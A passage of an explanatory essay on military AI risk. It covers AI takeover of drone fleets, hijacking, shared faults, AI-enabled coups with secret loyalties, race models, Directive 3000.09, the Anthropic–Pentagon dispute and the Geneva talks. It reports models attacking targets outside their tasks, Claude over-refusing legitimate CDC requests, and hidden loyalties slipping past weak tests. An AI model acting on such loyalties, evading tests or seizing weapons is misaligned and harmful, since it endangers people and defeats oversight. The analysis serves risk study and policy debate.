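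The condition on deployment could be met gradually. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which operators at first command drone fleets remotely, but armies then hand almost all control to AI because it is far better at coordinating tens of millions of drones at once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that as this happens, operations become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. An officer who approves a plan for 10,000 drones is still formally in charge, but can't check what each drone will do.

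Even then, the AI would have to keep control of its forces after people realised what it was doing. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that AI systems already operating large numbers of drones could defend territory. Other states might then hesitate to attack, as they do with many small countries today. This is more plausible if the territory includes a power station and people willing to run it. Without these, the army could cut the AI's links to its weapons and wait for their batteries to run out.

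A military AI could do great damage without trying to seize power. Turchin and Denkenberger divide a future military AI into five functions: strategic planning, control of forces, nuclear deterrence, weapons development and cyberattack. They think each could fail catastrophically even if the AI never improved itself. A planning system might advise its government to strike first because it won't get another chance, and a control system might send one wrong order to every unit. They also point out that skill at board games doesn't make a program a good general, because generals have often won wars by breaking the accepted rules. This weakness makes an AI less likely to succeed in a takeover, but it also raises the chance that it will recommend something disastrous.

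### An attacker who captures a fleet

An outside AI, or people using one, could try to break into the network that controls an army's weapons. AISI's tests show that AI's hacking skill has improved enormously, so models have already demonstrated the necessary ability to some extent. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* reports Dubber and Lazar's argument that the most urgent military danger comes from AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. These agents don't need to be superintelligent. They can copy themselves, spread across many computers and keep backups, so destroying one machine doesn't destroy the agent.

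Disabling an armed fleet is much easier than commanding it. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers got into the management system of the satellite company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems, including some that the Ukrainian army relied on. To make weapons attack new targets, the hackers would have had to send orders that the weapons accepted as genuine and know how to operate each type. There is no public record of anyone capturing a large armed fleet and using it against its owners.

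Weapons also differ a great deal in how they communicate. Some drones, such as the later V2Us, have no radio, so an attacker can't redirect them in flight. But their owners can't recall them either, even if somebody tampered with their software before launch. Leaving out the radio therefore protects a weapon only if its supplier and the depot that loads its software are secure.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a computer virus containing some narrow AI, which would have to adapt to each kind of weapon it infected. They expect that antivirus companies could prepare if such viruses appeared gradually and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden, synchronised attack might leave no time for this.

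Civilian machines may be easier to capture. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency services. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of America's container traffic. The scenario assumes human-level AI and far more capable robots than those in use today. Even after such a terrible attack, the attackers would still face the American army.

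### One fault in many weapons

Identical software can make thousands of weapons fail together without an attacker or a disloyal AI. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day of a fault that makes it attack the wrong side. If the faults are independent, about ten drones will go wrong every day, and soldiers will soon notice and ground the rest. If all the drones share one fault that appears under the same conditions, then on average nothing will happen on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 10,000 will go wrong on the remaining day. Both cases average ten failures a day, but only the shared fault could destroy an army.

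Using several suppliers reduces this danger. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the drones and their faults are independent, the chance that all fail on the same day is

$$0.001^4 = 10^{-12}.$$

The chance that at least one of the four quarters fails rises to about 0.4%, so accidents would be more frequent but smaller. In practice, different suppliers often use the same chips and free software, so their faults would be less independent than this figure assumes.

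A civilian accident in July 2024 showed how quickly a shared fault can spread. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update in a little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

Some weapons already share enough software for a similar accident. Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones all have the same basic kind of terminal guidance, and different Russian drones contain the same Nvidia computers. However, a fault is much more likely to make a drone miss or crash than attack its own side. A fault also wouldn't directly give anyone power, though it could leave a country defenceless against an opponent whose weapons still worked.

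Opposing armies can make a shared failure worse. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two military AIs, each programmed to kill everybody on the other side. Together they would have the same effect as one AI programmed to kill everyone. Real armies don't define their enemies so broadly, but the example shows that two systems could together cause a catastrophe while each follows its instructions.

### A few people with obedient machines

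People who want to seize power have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within about three hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists soldiers' ability to refuse unethical orders among the limits on traditional weapons.

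Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could remove this limit in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three things that would make a coup easier:

- AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, for example because a president orders the army to buy robots that obey the president alone.
- Systems with secret loyalties, which appear to follow the law but serve whoever tampered with them. The culprit could be an executive at the company that built them, and the loyalty might carry over if those systems helped to build later ones.
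- Exclusive access to very capable AI, which could plan a coup, find weaknesses in the other side's computers and do the work of thousands of staff who might otherwise object.

The authors note that plotters might not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. A small calculation shows why partial automation matters. If a coup needs $n$ commanders to obey and each does so with probability $q$, the chance that all of them obey is $q^n$. With 20 commanders who are each 90% likely to obey, it is

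$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

If machines replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to $0.9^5$, or 59%. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so their choices are not independent. That may help plotters even more, because a few robot units that quickly seize the capital could convince everyone else that the coup has succeeded.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the threat could come from foreign enemies, people at the companies that build military systems, or leaders already in office who want to escape legal limits on their power. Leaders in office have the easiest task because they can buy the systems openly and choose who controls them. Company insiders would have to hide a system's loyalty to them from government testers, but this may be possible because current tests for hidden aims are weak.

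In 2026 the condition on deployment is still far from being met. The war in Ukraine has produced millions of drones, but most of them need pilots. A coup also depends on guarding buildings, arresting people and controlling crowds, which soldiers and police still do almost everywhere. Nobody has publicly shown that a military AI has a secret loyalty, though a successful one would be hard to detect. A leader with a loyal drone unit could already use it to intimidate opponents, but would need many willing people to run it and to hold the capital.

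A machine that never refuses an order could help to overthrow a democracy, so designers could build machines that refuse illegal orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that helped to prevent nuclear war. But an army also needs its weapons to obey lawful orders in seconds, and it could lose a war if they refuse too readily. Software may not be able to tell whether an order is lawful when the government and the courts disagree.

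A perfectly loyal AI wouldn't stop a small group from seizing power, and may make it more likely. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that owners who could reliably control an AI might well use it to seek domination. They also expect that the first person to try would be unusually reckless and power-hungry, because more cautious people would hold back.

Samuel Martin is more sceptical about global dictatorship. His *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates a totalitarian takeover of the world as having low plausibility, and war made worse by AI as having moderate plausibility. He acknowledges that these ratings rest on initial judgement rather than rigorous evidence. They are also of little use for judging the risk of a coup in one country, which is a much smaller undertaking and has happened hundreds of times without AI.

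A coup could also open the way for an AI with aims of its own. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people available to control it. This seems right, because the officers the plotters would want to replace with machines are the people who could switch those machines off.

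### Fuel, repair and opposing forces

Anyone who captured a large number of weapons would struggle to keep using them. Aircraft need fuel, mechanics and runways, and guns need ammunition. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. If an AI captured 100,000 attack drones and used them as fast as Russia is thought to build them, about 19,000 a day, it would run out in just over five days. People would then have to make more drones, deliver them and fit the warheads.

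Michael Vermeer led a RAND team that examined whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. Control of weapons provides only one of these. The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive.

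The research group AI Impacts argues that AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would also doom itself. A sensible AI would wait until machines could do this work, but one that didn't understand its dependence on people, or didn't care about surviving, might not wait.

These objections are strong against scenarios in which AI causes extinction or tries to rule without people, but much weaker against a coup. After most successful coups, engineers, drivers and mechanics go back to work because they need their wages or fear punishment, and an AI with money or hostages could exploit the same motives. A coup may also be over in a day or two, before supplies run short. If the captured weapons are nuclear, a lack of supplies doesn't help, since one use would be enough to kill millions.

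Opposing forces are a bigger obstacle. Nobody can capture every army at once, because states use different networks, suppliers and codes, and keep many of their weapons off networks. A rebel fleet would face the rest of its own country's forces, and probably foreign forces too if it threatened other countries. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that any advantage from limited AI would be far smaller than a superintelligence's and might require a physical war. They suggest a limited AI could still win, for example by helping the secret service of a nuclear superpower make better use of the soldiers, money and information it already has. In that case, people would supply most of what the AI lacked.

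### How automation would weaken these obstacles

Armies are beginning to automate supply as well as combat. Many of the ground robots in Ukraine carry ammunition to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, although people still load, repair and usually steer them. A fleet that could refuel and rearm itself from automated depots would outlast an army's attempt to cut off its supplies.

An AI-controlled weapons fleet is a long way from operating without people, because its supply chain would fail if any essential step were missing. Even if machines handled every step from the warehouse to the launcher, the fleet would still need new batteries, explosives and chips, and advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on thousands of suppliers. If 90% of this work were automated, people could still stop the fleet by refusing to do the remaining 10%. They would have to refuse sooner if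 the depots were well stocked, because the fleet could keep running on those supplies.

Automation may also weaken people's ability to recover. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might not be enough trained people to fix the damage after an attack by hijacked robots. Similarly, an army that had replaced its mechanics, pilots and signallers with machines might be unable to fight after disconnecting a disloyal system, so its commanders would be slower to disconnect it.

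Shared software would reduce the protection that comes from having many separate weapons. The American CHAOS project, for example, is meant to make drones from different makers work together. This is militarily useful because forces that can't exchange information fight badly. But if one program can direct every type of drone, an attacker or a disloyal AI needs to control only that program.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones, because a machine built for one task is less useful to a hijacker. Their advice concerns civilian robots, but the same reasoning applies to military supply vehicles and repair machines. A truck that can't carry weapons and a loading machine that works only after a person unlocks it would keep some of the dependence on people that now makes a machine takeover so difficult. These machines would also be slower and more expensive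 in wartime, when an army would be most tempted to remove the lock.

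## Military competition and the attempts to set rules

Armies sometimes field AI that they don't fully trust, because they fear an opponent will do so first. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its manual on how American forces choose targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the manual says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

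### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how rivals can each make a sensible choice and all end up in more danger. The model is about teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, not about weapons.

In the model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means winning depends more on capability than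 on skipping precautions.

Suppose two hostile states are racing, with $e=1$ and $\mu=1.5$, and neither knows how capable either side is. Both start at the same level of safety, and one considers reducing its own by a small amount $\varepsilon$. That raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/1.5$, and each extra win is worth $s$. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/2$. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

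$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1.5}\,s=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=0.75.$$

The other state reasons the same way, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Neither gains anything, because each still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe. In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose $s=\mu/(en)$, or complete safety if this value is more than 1.

The risk changes when the states know more about their capabilities. If each knows only its own capability, a weak state knows it must take risks to win. In the example, a state with capability $x$ chooses safety $x/2$. If both capabilities are public, the stronger state always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. A state that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could overtake a more careful leader by abandoning nearly all precautions. The next table gives the average risk of disaster,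 calculated from the model's formulas with $\mu=1.5$ throughout.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two rivals, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five rivals, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, except when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, if there are many teams, the winner is unlikely to be a weak team that took risks.

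Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In the example, though, nearly all the extra danger comes from each state learning its own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well raises the risk by only two percentage points, and slightly reduces it when enmity is lower.

A later result suggests the opposite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a cautious pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Rivals who meet repeatedly can each hold back as long as the other does, but only if they can see what the other is doing.

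Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round went. These patterns came from exploratory analysis rather than preregistered predictions, and the race was short and simple. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real failure could harm other people.

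Other writers doubt that racing is in a state's interest at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual argument that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that this overestimates the benefits of winning and overlooks that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a state may be safer holding back, even if it cares only about its own interests. This argument will affect decisions only if officials believe it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

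### Where military AI fits the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model fits military AI well in one respect, because enmity between armies is high. For a country fighting an invasion, the enemy's success may be worse than a serious accident with its own weapons. That would put enmity, $e$, above 1, a case the model leaves out. Armies can also save time by skipping safety work, such as testing in bad weather or rechecking old intelligence.

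The model fits an arms race over drones less well in other ways. Such a race has no finishing line. The side that fields a better drone gets an advantage for a few months, until its opponent copies the drone or finds a way to stop it. Each race is therefore less desperate than in the model, but there are many more of them.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which would be roughly true of an accidental nuclear war. But when a targeting system selects the wrong people, most of the harm falls on foreign civilians. The army that skipped the checks loses much less, so it may take even less care than the model predicts.

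On the other hand, cutting safety doesn't always make a weapon better. A reader argued in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, that developers need some safety for a system to work in the real world at all. A drone that attacks its own side is a bad weapon, so its owners will fix that fault even if no law requires it. They have much less incentive to fix a fault that mostly endangers civilians.

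### The law of war and Directive 3000.09

The main legal limits on military AI come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking what a target is. These duties fall on people, whatever weapon they use, so a commander who sends an autonomous drone over a town must judge beforehand whether it can attack lawfully there.

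No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the general laws of war are hard to enforce when a software fault causes the harm. A war-crimes prosecutor usually has to show that somebody meant to attack civilians or knowingly took an unacceptable risk, so if nobody foresaw the fault, there may be nobody to convict.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise this judgement before launch, by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, although people often think it does. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between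 weapons and kinds of warfare.

Most of the directive concerns procedure:

- Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If it can't finish an attack within the set time and area, it must stop or ask its operator.
- If the software later changes how the weapon behaves, including through machine learning, they must test it again.
- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three before the armed forces field it.
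- The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in case of "urgent military need".

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and any change to the directive, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But the waiver is still available in exactly the circumstances where the race model predicts that a state will cut back on safety.

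By December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version of the directive, but the policy around it had changed. In January Hegseth ordered every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". In June President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and tells Hegseth to update departmental policy. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the department's definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

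The revised targeting manual may matter more in practice. It describes a current approach in which a person starts each action, and a future move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing present practice, but neither makes clear how long that practice will last.

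### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute developed, drawing on both sides' emails and statements.

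Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, between December and March. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon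 switch suppliers if it preferred.

Anthropic gave two arguments against autonomous weapons. It said that its models were not reliable enough, an objection that would no longer apply if they became so, and that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The incidents of 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked targets outside their tasks, make the reliability claim plausible. But the claim rested on Anthropic's own judgement of its product, and no published test shows how often Claude would attack the wrong target.

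Hegseth made the Pentagon's main argument on 24 February, when he told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California judge later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

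Michael set out the security case in a memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

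Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, makes a broader version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its product will work when soldiers need it. This is a reasonable concern even if the supplier is honest. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this.

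Much less evidence supports the fear of sabotage. Nobody disputed the evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

Trump had already ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal designation relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

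| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticism, and honest contract terms are not sabotage | Training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive |

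The California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but wrote that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with that decision because its own case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The appeals court's majority read "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's repost of an ABC News report, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

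The judges in the majority had raised Claude's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited much the same problem in arguing that Claude should not control lethal weapons. If unpredictability is a good reason to distrust Claude, it is also a reason to distrust the models that replace it. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box AI.

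In December 2026 the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling did not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

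The Pentagon is right that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But "all lawful uses" limits very little, because no law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. The agreement reportedly bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where human control is required. Its effect depends on which rules require that control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve each target. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

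A single supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard. It can delay one use of one model, but a customer with several suppliers can choose the one that sets the fewest conditions. Only governments could make a rule that applied to every supplier and to other countries' armies.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

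Supporters of new rules hoped for a breakthrough at the review conference of 16–20 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and votes by majority, passed a resolution calling for negotiations. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cited by the Turkish broadcaster Anews, 163 states supported this call. That is more than four in five UN members, but such a resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate.

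Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference start negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines that kill without human control. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weaker agreement. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

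After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts can recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, since the experts previously discussed elements of a possible instrument and now have a mandate to develop one, but any state that objected in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

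The parties also disagree about what they would be regulating. At a session in March, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Other delegations thought this too weak. An army could meet that standard by having a careful officer launch the weapon, even if nobody could stop it afterwards.

### Whether a treaty would work

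The race model supports the case for a treaty. In the two-state example, both states would be better off if they stayed completely safe, but either would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. An agreement could keep both safe if each could trust the other to comply. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This would still allow systems such as the Phalanx gun.

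Verification is the most serious technical objection. A drone that needs a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference can be a setting in its software. Suppose 5% of a country's drones break the rules and inspectors examine 100 chosen at random. They would find at least one offender with a probability of

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Inspectors could not rely on a check of a drone's software, because the owner could show them a compliant version and load another an hour after they left. Armies would also resist letting foreigners read the code, because an enemy could learn from it what the weapon looks for and how to deceive it.

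Hardware is easier to check, as the missing antennas on the drone in Zaporizhzhia showed. A treaty could require certain weapons to have a radio link, or a tamper-resistant record of who approved each attack. A weapon built without a required radio would be clear evidence of a violation, although having a radio would not prove that anyone used it, and jamming can cut the link. States could also limit externally visible features, such as a drone's range or the size of its warhead.

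A weapons treaty can be useful without inspections, but it is easier to break. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Even so, almost every state has renounced biological weapons, and those that develop them have to hide it. A similar stigma would be harder to create for autonomous drones, which armies already use openly and find valuable.

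Ukraine has the strongest claim to need autonomous weapons, because it faces Russian jamming and is short of soldiers. It made a similar argument of military necessity about landmines in June 2025, when President Zelensky decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, arguing that Russia had never joined it and used such mines on a huge scale. A ban on autonomous weapons that bound Ukraine but not Russia would likewise leave Russia free to use weapons that Ukraine could not.

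Yet LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were willing to accept one. A protocol could still meet Ukraine's military needs if it allowed terminal guidance towards a target that a pilot has chosen, because such guidance solves much of the jamming problem. Ukraine would also have little to fear from a protocol that Russia rejected, because the conference could not adopt it without consensus. Its position therefore doesn't show that it would give up weapons like the Hornet while the war continues.

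States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. They would no longer need American or Russian consent, but the countries whose weapons matter most would probably not join. Such a treaty could still discourage companies in member states from making or exporting the weapons, and make it harder for armed groups to obtain them. It would do much less to slow competition between the largest military powers.

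### Decision-support systems

The proposed rules would cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia but probably not the software involved in the much deadlier strike at Minab. In March the chair of the Geneva talks circulated a draft that defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. When Maven or Lavender proposes a target and an officer approves it, a person has intervened, however briefly. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

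A strict treaty could even encourage armies to rely more on decision support. If drones may not choose their own targets, an army can have software choose them and an officer approve one every 20 seconds. Approvals that brief would still satisfy the definition.

Humanitarian law still requires the officer to take feasible precautions in such cases, but it sets no minimum review time and does not specify which evidence the reviewer must see. In 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which covers more than weapons but is voluntary. Binding rules on decision support could require a recent image of every fixed target, a check against evidence the software did not use, and a record of what the reviewer examined. They would be even harder to verify than rules on drones, because the reviews happen inside an army's own headquarters. They would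 also require the United States and Israel, among others, to accept limits on software they already use in war.
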